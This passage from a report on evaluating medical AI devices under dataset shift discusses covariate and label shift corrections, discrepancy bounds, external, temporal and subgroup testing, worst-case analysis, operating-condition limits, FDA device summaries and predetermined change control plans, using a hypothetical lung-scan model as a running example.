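Any kind of input that occurs in deployment must also occur in the source data. No weight can make up for a scanner with no test cases, and a scanner with very few is nearly as bad. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 lung scans came from a machine that produces half of a new hospital's scans. Each would get a weight of about 250, so one more error among them would raise the estimated error by 2.5 percentage points. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) names this uncontrolled variance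 as the main drawback of the method.

A maker with unlabelled deployment data can estimate the weights and see which are large, but cannot check whether P(y|x) has stayed the same. Unlabelled data can't even provide evidence of a change, because any mix of inputs is compatible with an unchanged P(y|x).

For images, the covariate shift assumption, that the same scan carries the same probability of disease in both settings, may also be too weak to help. No two scans are exactly alike, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the same scan to carry a different probability. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example using numbers on a line. The source cases lie at evenly spaced points and all have outcome 0. The deployment cases lie midway between them and all have outcome 1. No point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds trivially,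 and the sets lie so close together that the paper's measure of the distance between them is small. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source gets nearly every deployment case wrong. An analyst who relies on covariate shift therefore also has to assume that similar scans have similar probabilities of disease, and has to choose the right sense of "similar".

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures the error that results when the assumption is wrong. The researchers used public data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. They lowered the subscribers' recorded activity either by sampling more of the inactive users, which is a real change in the population, or by setting the activity of a random half of the records to zero, as a failed database join might. They then compared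 importance weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a labelled old one on the assumption that the outcome stayed the same while the recorded inputs changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
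|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the change it assumed but worse than doing nothing for the other. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had not changed. The faults were simulated, but the ambiguity is realistic. Leest and colleagues resolve it with evidence from outside the input distribution, such as a log of failed joins. The researchers in Grampian did something similar when they used the image files to trace Mia's sudden rise in recalls to a software upgrade.

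### Correcting for label shift

Lipton and colleagues begin with a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In the training data 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model flags about that share. Then, in January, it flags 5%. If only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, its new frequency q follows from the share of patients flagged:

share flagged = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q)

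In the example with the finding, 0.55 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), so q = 0.5. Since sensitivity and specificity have not changed, accuracy must be 85%. With more than two outcomes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, and Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true frequencies as the samples grow. This holds even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its predictions distinguish the outcomes.

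The estimate of q, the share of people who are ill, is more precise when the model better distinguishes ill people from healthy ones. If a model flags 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, solving for q means dividing by 0.7, the difference between the two rates, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of about 1.4 points in q. If the model flags 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy ones, the divisor is 0.1 and the same error becomes ten points. A maker can measure this weakness before release. It can also confirm that its source data include every outcome it expects, but not that no new disease will appear.

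Unlabelled data can occasionally refute the assumption that P(x|y) is unchanged, but cannot confirm it. If the finding appeared in 15% of people, no value of q would fit, because even a population with no illness would produce 20%. But a figure between 20% and 90% always fits some q, whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose the new patients have earlier disease, so that only 70% of the ill have the finding. If the finding appears in 55% of everyone tested, then 70% of everyone tested are ill and the model's accuracy is 73%. The correction would still give estimates of 50% ill and 85% accuracy.

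### Bounds based on discrepancy

Importance weighting and label-shift correction each require one part of the joint distribution to stay exactly the same. Discrepancy bounds drop this requirement but provide only a ceiling on the deployment error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one that later work often builds on. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

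R_deployment(f) ≤ R_source(f) + d/2 + λ

Both d and λ depend on the class of models under consideration. Two models in the class may disagree more often on source inputs than on deployment inputs, or less often, and d is twice the largest such gap for any pair. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and deployment error that any single model in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let f* be the model that achieves λ. If f is wrong about a deployment case, then either f* is also wrong or the two models disagree. The deployment error of f is therefore at most the deployment error of f* plus the rate at which f and f* disagree in deployment. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. They disagree on a source case only when at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source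 errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

A maker can measure R_source(f) in a held-out test and estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but it cannot learn λ without deployment outcomes. In the example, the class can consist of all four possible rules for turning a yes-or-no finding into a prediction. The model's source error is 0.19, and d/2 is 0.28, the rise in the frequency of the finding. But λ is 0.34 under label shift, 0.29 under covariate shift and 0.55 if the meaning of the finding has completely reversed. The resulting ceilings on the deployment error are 0.81, 0.76 and 1.02, while the true errors are 0.15, 0.37 and 1. All three ceilings are valid, but they would be of little use to a regulator. The first, for example, guarantees only that the model will be right at least 19% of the time.

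The bound is more useful when λ is small, which requires one rule that works well in both places. In medicine there is often some reason to expect such a rule, since a radiologist who changes hospitals doesn't have to relearn what a disease looks like. But this is still an assumption about deployment, and better training methods do not remove the need for it. In their 2010 impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues proved that without deployment labels, neither covariate shift with similar inputs nor covariate shift with a low λ guarantees successful training. One popular approach trains a model to extract features that look the same in both places. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues constructed a simple case in which such a model has a low source error and can still fail in deployment. According to Ben-David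 and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, the number of samples needed can also grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and deployment are related, although in some settings most of the sample can be unlabelled.

### Models with the same test score

A test score can also mislead because many different models could get the same score. Training a neural network involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets its starting values, and a developer who retrains with a new seed gets a different model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

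Suppose the maker of the lung model trains it twice and both versions reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. One relies on the texture of scarring, while the other relies partly on image brightness, which happened to correlate with the disease at the four source hospitals. A test on held-out data from those hospitals cannot distinguish the versions, because brightness helps predict the disease there. They might behave very differently at a hospital with another scanner.

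D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and ran stress tests, which check how a model responds to particular groups or changes in the input. In every application, models with equivalent held-out scores gave different stress-test results.

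Variation between models distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which every top-scoring model relies on the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the surgeons' judgement, so any model that did as well as possible on those images would have used it, and retraining with a new seed would not have helped. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that would work well in deployment may be among those with the top score, but the held-out test cannot distinguish it from the others.

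This makes updates harder to approve. If the first version of the lung model has worked well in 200 hospitals and a retrained version matches its held-out score, the first version's record is weaker evidence about the new version than it seems. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires, which subgroup and stress tests are meant to do.

### Whether real shifts are milder

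Nobody expects there to be a hospital where the finding means the opposite of what it used to. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) object that theory rarely guarantees high accuracy on data quite unlike the training data, even though many models do well on it. One example is the hospital admission model that still ranked patients well after several years.

They instead assume that some representation of the inputs makes source and deployment cases comparable while keeping the information needed for a diagnosis. The amount of data a developer needs then depends on how hard that representation is to find. Suppose the candidates for the lung model are texture and brightness, and texture is the right one. If brightness predicts disease poorly in the source hospitals, the developer can rule it out with source data alone. If it predicts disease well there but the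 new hospital's scans have brightness values unlike any in the source data, unlabelled scans from the new hospital will reveal the problem. If texture and brightness both look normal at the new hospital but point to different diagnoses, the developer needs labelled cases from that hospital, though perhaps only a few. This helps explain why models can succeed on data very different from their source data. But a regulator can't use it to determine which situation a particular product is in, and the existence of a suitable representation is itself an assumption about deployment.

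Experiments with accuracy estimators test the objection more directly. These methods predict a model's accuracy on new data without using the outcomes, and researchers then compare the prediction with its actual accuracy. Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator can always work, then proposed one that often does, average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses the model's confidence in each prediction. The lung model has an error rate of 10% on the source data, so ATC would find the confidence level below which 10% of source scans fall. If 16% of a new hospital's scans fell below that level, ATC would predict an error rate of 16% there.

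On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, ATC's average error was between about 1 and 2 percentage points, depending on how it measured confidence. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its average error was about 3 points. *ALSA* (2025) reports average errors of 1.2 to 5.7 points for seven estimators on one such variant. So when researchers collect a new test set in much the same way as the original, the worst case is a poor guide to the actual error.

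The estimates get worse when the new data contain subgroups absent from training, for example when a model that learned to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. On four test collections of this kind, ATC's average error ranged from about 7 to 20 points, though it was still more accurate than the other methods Garg and colleagues tried.

Later comparisons are less favourable to ATC. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, tested a range of methods on 18 benchmark shifts and found average errors from 6.5 to 14.9 points. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, ATC was off by about 12 points, four times its error in the original paper. The newer study used partly different networks and included models from several stages of training, so an estimator's accuracy seems to depend on the model as well as the shift.

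The same study introduced a method called FRAP, which uses a large general-purpose image model as a second opinion. FRAP had the lowest average error but was best on only 6 of the 18 shifts. On the CIFAR-10 variants it was off by 2.1 points, while averaging the model's own confidence was off by 11.5. But on handwritten digits, FRAP was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by 2.0. Someone without the true labels would not have known which estimate was closer.

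Medical regulators also need more than accuracy. If 95% of patients are healthy, accuracy mostly reflects how the model treats healthy people. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates several performance measures, and tests it on photographs, skin lesions and MRI scans. The skin-lesion model was trained on one collection and tested on seven others from different institutions. Across the three classification tasks, MOVAL's average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, the share of flags that are correct. Some of these tasks had many rare categories, which are especially hard. But even on the ten-category task, the error for sensitivity was 9.5 points, nearly twice the 5% margin allowed by the researchers who tested Google's mammography system.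 An estimate with that much error could not establish whether a model had stayed within such a margin.

MOVAL's developers acknowledge that the problem has no general solution without assumptions. They designed the tool for changes in equipment and imaging protocol. For the best results, they advise users to check that the meaning of the labels and the patient population have not changed, but a new hospital may well have different patients. These estimators also need inputs from deployment, which a maker does not have for hospitals that sign up after approval. The estimators may therefore be more useful for checking a model when a hospital installs it, or for detecting a fall in performance after release.

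For severe shifts, the developers recommend a small labelled sample from the new setting. In the example with the finding, 82% of people who have the finding are ill under label shift, 33% under covariate shift and 17% if the scanner is faulty. Establishing the true diagnosis for 20 of these people would usually be enough to tell label shift from the other two, because doctors would expect about 16, 7 or 3 of them to be ill, respectively. Estimating sensitivity takes more labels. To know the lung model's sensitivity at a new hospital to within about 6 percentage points, the maker would need about 100 patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have it, finding that many would mean establishing the diagnosis for about 2,000 people. The estimate would hold only for that hospital, and only until its data changed again.

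## Ways to strengthen testing before approval

No test can cover every shift in the data, but testing a model at other hospitals, on later patients or on altered scans is better than testing it on a random sample of the maker's own source data. The maker can also report results for separate groups and ask for approval in a narrower set of conditions.

### Testing at other sites

The maker of the lung model could test it on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), three FDA statisticians, recommend this kind of external test in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*. They warn that test data can resemble the training data "too well", either because a developer split one database at random or because both sets came from the same site. Ideally, the test data would come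 from several health systems and overlap little with the training data in place or time.

An external test covers whatever shifts are present at the new sites. A fifth hospital might have older patients (covariate shift), less disease (label shift) and radiologists who define the disease differently (concept shift). The test measures the total effect of these shifts, and nobody has to assume that some part of the distribution stayed the same.

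Results of such tests vary widely. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. Models trained on images from a single region also did badly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected those images to contain fewer misleading cues. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside data, and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2%.

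An average over many tests can hide variation between sites. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found similar average sensitivity in 20 studies with only internal tests (0.92) and nine studies with external ones (0.90). But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. The studies tested different models, so some of that spread is not due to differences between sites. Still, it supports the advice in *TRIAGE*, a proposed framework for assessing medical AI, to report results for each site as well as the pooled average.

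Testing at only a few sites can easily miss a problem. If the lung model would work badly at one hospital in ten, a test at four randomly chosen hospitals would have a 66% chance of including none of those hospitals. The maker would need to test at 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one. Real test sites are also not a random sample, since some hospitals are much better equipped than others to share data.

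Each extra site also costs money, because someone has to obtain the scans and establish the correct diagnoses. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, say the cost of collecting such datasets is often prohibitive. They add that if nobody can say how the sites differ, a good result supports only limited conclusions about the next site. Testing at the hospital that will use the model avoids this problem, but usually has to wait until there is a customer.

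### Testing on the most recent period

A maker can also train its model on older scans and test it on the newest. This tests the model on changes at the source hospitals between the two periods, such as new scanners or an ageing population, and requires no new data.

An experiment with satellite images shows how much a test can miss when its data comes from the same period as the training data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) compared four models that sort images into 62 kinds of building and land use. All four were trained on images from 2003 to 2013. The researchers tested them on other images from those years and then on images from 2016 to 2018.

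| Model | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The first model builds on CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. It performed no better than two of the others on the earlier images, but it held up best on the later ones. A developer who had set aside the last few years of the earlier period for testing might have noticed the difference before release.

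The method tests the model against one stretch of the past. If no hospital upgraded its scanners in that stretch, the test does not measure the effect of upgrades. The newest usable data may also be fairly old, because the reference standard takes time to establish. The test of Google's mammography system used 39 months of follow-up, so a similar test could not include any scan from the previous three years.

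Holding out recent data for testing also means the model can't learn from it. Many developers would want to retrain on all the data after the test, but the product would then be a different model from the one they tested. D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models with the same score can behave differently when conditions change.

### Stress tests with altered inputs

In a stress test, the maker alters scans with known diagnoses, for instance by making them brighter, noisier or slightly rotated, and checks whether the model's output changes. The alterations don't change the patient's disease, so nobody has to establish a new diagnosis, which keeps the test cheap. The test covers changes in how a condition appears in the data, as long as the maker can imitate them.

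Chen and colleagues describe repeat measurement as a basic stress test. Staff scan the same patient twice, with the same operator or a different one, and compare the model's outputs. If the outputs vary a lot, the maker can improve the model before paying for a large clinical study.

The approach also works for medical records. Some hospital warning systems lost calibration as more of their expected inputs went missing. Before release, their developers could have deleted recent vital signs or laboratory results from test records and measured the effect.

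A stress test covers only changes that its designers thought of and knew how to imitate. Kheiron could have altered the contrast of its mammograms in many ways without reproducing the change that the software upgrade made. Developers also often add altered copies of images to the training data to make a model more robust. If the stress test then uses the same alterations, a pass is weak evidence that the model can handle others.

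### Results by subgroup

If a maker knows how well its model works in each group of patients, it can calculate what would happen if the mix of groups changed. Take a model that is correct for 95% of patients under 65, 90% of those aged 65 to 79 and 70% of those aged 80 or over. In the test, these groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of cases, so its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 70% = 93%

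At a hospital with many more old patients, where the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, it is

0.40 × 95% + 0.30 × 90% + 0.30 × 70% = 86%

Overall accuracy is an average of the three group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of patients, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. As long as the group accuracies stay the same, no mix of these patients can bring overall accuracy below 70%. The maker can calculate this minimum without deployment data.

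Testers can also define the groups by outcome. The lung model is correct for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it, so under pure label shift its accuracy would stay at 90% however common the disease became.

The bound does not apply to a group that was missing from the test, such as children. It also fails if accuracy changes within a group. A new scanner might make the model worse at every age, or a hospital's patients aged 80 or over might mostly be over 90. Narrower age groups help when the mix of ages within a group differs, but leave fewer cases in each group.

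Small groups are already very hard to test. If patients aged 80 or over make up 5% of a 300-case test, there are only 15 of them. If the model is correct for 11, its observed accuracy is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. A cautious regulator would then put the floor at 48%. To estimate an accuracy of 70% to within 5 percentage points, the maker would need about 320 patients from this group, or roughly 6,500 cases if it sampled patients of all ages as they came. It would be cheaper to recruit extra patients aged 80 or over and give them less weight in the overall figure.

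An overall score on its own guarantees very little about a small group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology*, give a formula for the lowest score that a group could have:

lowest possible group score = 1 − (1 − overall score) / group's share of cases

If overall accuracy is 93% and a group makes up 5% of patients, the result is below zero, so the model could be wrong about every patient in the group. Walston and colleagues apply the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for chest X-rays with an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%, assuming they also made up 47% of the patients with disease. This figure is the lowest the arithmetic allows and is not evidence that the program works less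 well for women.

Measuring sensitivity takes even larger samples than measuring accuracy because only patients with the disease count. For a program that detects tuberculosis with a sensitivity of about 90%, Walston and colleagues estimate that a test needs 139 infected patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the test needs about 2,800 people in total. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined may be too small to compare the sexes.

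### Worst-case analysis

Subgroup results are only useful if somebody chooses the right groups, and a model may do worst for patients with a combination of traits that nobody thought to check. Li and colleagues therefore consider every group above a minimum size. The maker chooses a set of attributes, such as age, sex and type of scanner, and a minimum group size, α, as a share of all cases. A second model estimates the first model's error rate for each combination of attributes. The worst-case error is the average error over the share α of cases with the highest estimated error, corrected for mistakes in the estimates.

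In the example with three age groups, let α be 20%. The worst fifth of cases consists of the oldest group, with an error of 30%, and the middle group, with an error of 10%:

(0.05 × 30% + 0.15 × 10%) / 0.20 = 15%

The worst-case accuracy is therefore 85%, both for every group that the chosen attributes can define and that makes up at least a fifth of the cases, and for any new mix in which no kind of patient becomes more than five times as common as in the test. The mix of 40%, 30% and 30% makes the oldest group six times as common, so α would have to be one sixth. The worst-case accuracy is then 84%, slightly below the actual 86%. A maker that expects only moderate changes in its mix of patients can therefore promise more than the 70% floor.

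The satellite experiment tested whether this analysis helps in choosing a model. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss (a measure of error that also accounts for the model's confidence) of the four models on the images from 2003 to 2013. The worst-case analysis of the same images favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, which was the most accurate on the later images. This is encouraging, though it is only one comparison of four models. On another task, predicting the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, four standard methods had similar average errors. All of them had much larger errors on the worst 5% of patients, up to six times the average.

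If the analysis puts no limit on how much the data can change, the worst case may be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which hospitals differ in how often they order a laboratory test. With no limit on the difference, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Limiting the size of the shift keeps the scenario realistic, but someone has to choose the limit, and they cannot learn from the source data how different the next hospital will be.

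Subbaswamy and colleagues deal with this partly by varying only one factor, how doctors order a laboratory test. They examined a sepsis model developed at a hospital where doctors ordered the test for 11% of emergency patients. Keeping the patients' demographics and the frequency of sepsis fixed, they estimated the model's accuracy under the patterns of test ordering that would harm it most. They then compared the estimate with results from a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them. The model was less accurate there than at the first hospital, and its accuracy was close to the estimated worst case for that rate of ordering. The analysis also showed that the model is likely to do worse at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selecting those who seem ill.

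Li and colleagues dispute the statistics behind this result, arguing that the proof contains important errors and that the method does not remove bias as its developers say. The match at the second hospital is some evidence that the method works in practice, but it is a single comparison.

Worst-case analysis reuses the test data, so it requires no new data collection, but it cannot cover anything those data lack. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that records from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events never seen in an emergency department occur. The analysis also does not cover concept shift, unless the shift amounts to a different mix of cases already in the test data.

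### Narrowing the claim

A maker that cannot show that its model works everywhere can limit its claim to the operating conditions under which it has tested the model. It can then check each input against those conditions and either refuse any case that does not meet them or refer it to a person. The lung model might accept only adult patients and scans from six types of scanner with listed software versions. Image files often record this information, as they did in Grampian.

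Automated driving relies heavily on restricting systems to specified operating conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, at first allowed these systems to drive only at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system must detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must bring the car to a safe stop. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars required makers to declare an ODD and certify that the car could not drive itself outside it.

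In aviation, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define operating conditions for the machine-learning component as well as for the aircraft's operation. They list the parameters that affect the component, with the range and distribution of each. For a camera system that finds runways, these might include altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun. The developer has to show that the training and test data cover the listed conditions, and the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within them during flight.

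Operating conditions are easier to specify for a car than for a diagnostic model. A car can measure its speed and often identify the type of road. A hospital can check a patient's age and the make of the scanner, but it may not know that the patient has a rare condition that looks like the lung disease. Checking each parameter separately also misses combinations that were never tested, such as a metal implant and a particular make of scanner, even if the test included each of them separately.

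Refusing cases can also make a model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues describe two skin-disease programs that use the same diagnostic model but different filters for poor images. The one that rejects more images may score higher simply because it has discarded more of the difficult cases. Suppose the lung model, which found 450 of 500 patients with the disease, refuses the scans of 60 of them, including 30 it would have missed. It now finds 420 of the remaining 440, and its sensitivity appears to rise from 90% to 95%, although the hospital still has to find someone to read the refused scans. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting a worst case that counts every refusal as an error, which here gives 420 out of 500, or 84%.

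No check on inputs can detect pure concept shift, because the inputs do not change. If specialists broaden the definition of the lung disease, scans with mild scarring still pass every check, but the model's answer is now wrong. If a city changed its rule on turning at a red light, a car's cameras would still record a normal junction. A check on individual patients can also miss label shift, since a disease may become rarer while each patient still looks typical.

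### The similarity-analysis proposal

Stated conditions such as age and scanner type describe a scan only roughly. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) proposes comparing the image itself with the images used to train and test the device. The paper comes from the Paragon Health Institute, a policy institute where Coleman runs the health care AI programme. It presents the method as a voluntary alternative to measures such as outside certification, which Coleman expects to be costly for rural hospitals.

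Under the proposal, called Digital Similarity Analysis, a hospital would upload a patient's image to secure software before using the device. The software would combine several scores, including the image's overall similarity to the training set and its similarity to the closest test image. Test images would count for more because the maker used them to check the device's performance. If the image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, seek a second check on its output, or trust that output less. The maker would not have to publish its data.

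The ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu had proposed using a model only for demographic groups in which it performs well. Coleman argues that such groups are too crude for this, because a patient from a poorly represented group may have an image much like the training images, while a patient from a well represented group may not. Comparing each patient's image with the training images would also detect differences caused by equipment, which a list of patient characteristics omits.

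The paper reports no experiment. Coleman acknowledges that an outlier is not necessarily a case the device will get wrong, and that researchers still need to establish how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. To protect trade secrets and keep costs down, the software would use general visual features instead of those the device relies on, so it might flag harmless differences and overlook small ones that change the device's output. Like any other input check, it would also miss concept shift, because it examines only the image.

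### Evidence behind authorised devices

The FDA publishes a summary of its decision on most devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 127 gave the number of test sites, with a median of four. Sample size appeared in 323, with a median of 300, so a typical test would include about 15 cases from a group that makes up 5% of the sample. Just 60 summaries reported performance by subgroup, although the share rose from 3% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19% of later ones.

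*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed up to August 2024 and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, 29% had information on sex subgroups and 23% on age subgroups, while 51% did not specify the study's design. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices. A clinical study was on record for 30% of the recalled devices and 57% of the rest. This difference does not show that testing prevents recalls, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 67% of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with 24% of the others.

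Tests at more than one site have become more common. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the summaries of nearly all 1,247 devices authorised up to mid-2025. The share that mentioned a multi-site test rose over the years from 20% to more than 50%, while the share with a prospective test, on patients enrolled for the purpose, stayed at around 10%. The language model agreed with human readers about multi-site testing in 86% to 90% of the cases they checked. However, a multi-site test is not always external, because the same sites may have supplied the training data.

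Published studies fill only some of the gaps. Walston and colleagues found 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on outside patients. Only 77 reported both patient numbers and product performance by sex, age or race, and newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025 to registered trials, nine of which reported any subgroup analysis. They found these trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they may have missed some.

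All these surveys cover only public information. The FDA may have received subgroup results that were left out of the public summaries, so a missing figure does not prove that the maker skipped the test. But a hospital choosing a product generally has to rely on the public record, which for most devices lacks the subgroup results needed to calculate even the simple case-mix bound.

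## Change plans approved in advance

Better tests before approval would uncover more of the lung model's weaknesses, but the maker would still have to repair the model when scanners, patients or definitions changed. Under a predetermined change control plan, or change plan, the regulator approves in advance the repairs the maker expects to make and the tests each repair must pass.

### The three parts of a plan

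The August 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and the impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, sort the changes that usually qualify under the FDA's guidance into three groups. The first improves measured performance, for example by retraining on new data. The second adds inputs or makes the product work with more equipment, and the third affects how people use it. The maker also states whether software or staff will carry out each change, and whether all hospitals will get the same version or the change will be local, such as giving each hospital its own threshold.

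The modification protocol has four components. The first, data management, covers how the maker will collect and label new cases and keep test cases apart from training cases. The second identifies which steps of training may change. The third contains the tests and the acceptance criteria, which are thresholds that a modified model must meet before release. According to the IMDRF, these criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The fourth explains how the maker will release the update and inform users. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance also calls for sequestered test data, which the model's developers cannot access.

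For the impact assessment, the IMDRF suggests comparing the unchanged product with versions that each include a single change. The maker should also consider how one change might affect another and, where possible, the effect of making them all.

In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the plan its legal force. Under this section, the FDA may approve a plan only if the device "remains safe and effective without any change". A maker therefore can't get an inadequate model approved by promising to improve it. This condition is easier to apply at approval than later, because a model that is safe in 2026 might need one of the changes listed in the plan to remain safe in 2028. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify users if a device changed under the plan does not work as intended.

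Section 515C also applies when a company using the 510(k) route compares its new device with an older one that has a change plan. The company must use the version of the older device that existed before any planned changes. This prevents one kind of gradual decline, in which each new product only has to match the latest updated version of the previous one.

### One retraining from start to finish

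Suppose the maker's plan allows it to retrain the lung model once a year on scans from new types of scanner. The network's design, its inputs and the intended use will stay the same. Staff will release each new version by hand, and every hospital will get the same one.

The protocol requires two tests. The first uses the original 10,000 test scans. Compared with the approved version, sensitivity may fall by at most 5 percentage points and specificity by at most 2, even at the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. The second uses scans from the new scanner at hospitals that supplied no training data, including scans of 150 patients with the disease. In this test, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 80%. A panel of three radiologists must confirm every diagnosis.

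Two years after approval, many hospitals buy a new scanner, and the model starts to miss cases on the new scanner's images. The maker collects scans, retrains the model and runs both tests. On the new scanner, the model finds 135 of the 150 patients, or 90%, with a confidence interval from 84% to 94%, so it passes the second test. But on the original scans it now raises 1,235 false alarms instead of 950. Its specificity has fallen from 90% to 87%, so it fails the first test.

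The maker is not allowed to release this version, even though it would help hospitals that have the new scanner. The IMDRF expects a plan to include a way to block any change that fails its criteria, and to explain how the maker will record and address the failure. The maker can try again within the protocol, perhaps by giving the new scans less weight in training. The second version finds 132 of the 150 patients, with a confidence interval from 82% to 92%. On the original scans, it raises 998 false alarms, a rate half a percentage point higher than the approved version's, and still finds 450 of the 500 patients with the disease. This version passes both tests, although each retry on the same scans increases the chance of passing by luck.

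The maker now releases the update, revises the product's label and tells hospitals what has changed. It keeps the test records in its quality management system but does not file a new application.

Suppose instead that the panel was short of time, so a single radiologist confirmed 60 of the 150 diagnoses, contrary to the protocol. The results might still meet every threshold, but section 515C exempts only a change that is "consistent with" the approved plan. On a plain reading, the maker has lost the exemption and must either file a new application or have the panel finish its work before release.

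The maker may also decide that the plan itself was a mistake. For example, it might want to let specificity fall by 4 points because doctors say they would accept more false alarms to find more disease. The maker generally can't make this change alone. Each change a plan covers would otherwise need an application, so the IMDRF expects that a revised plan will usually need authorisation again, though some countries may allow minor edits without it. In the United States, the FDA approves a plan as part of an application or notification, and section 515C has no separate procedure for a maker to amend it.

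### A list of repairs

A plan lists changes to the product rather than changes in the world, so the maker can write one without knowing the deployment data in advance. The maker needs to know only that new scanners will appear and that retraining will probably be the right response, not which hospitals will buy them, when, or what the images will look like. The acceptance tests can then use data that did not exist when the regulator approved the plan.

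The table applies this reasoning to several of the shifts described earlier.

| What changes | Likely repair | Could a plan include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals buy a new type of scanner | Retrain on scans from it | Yes |
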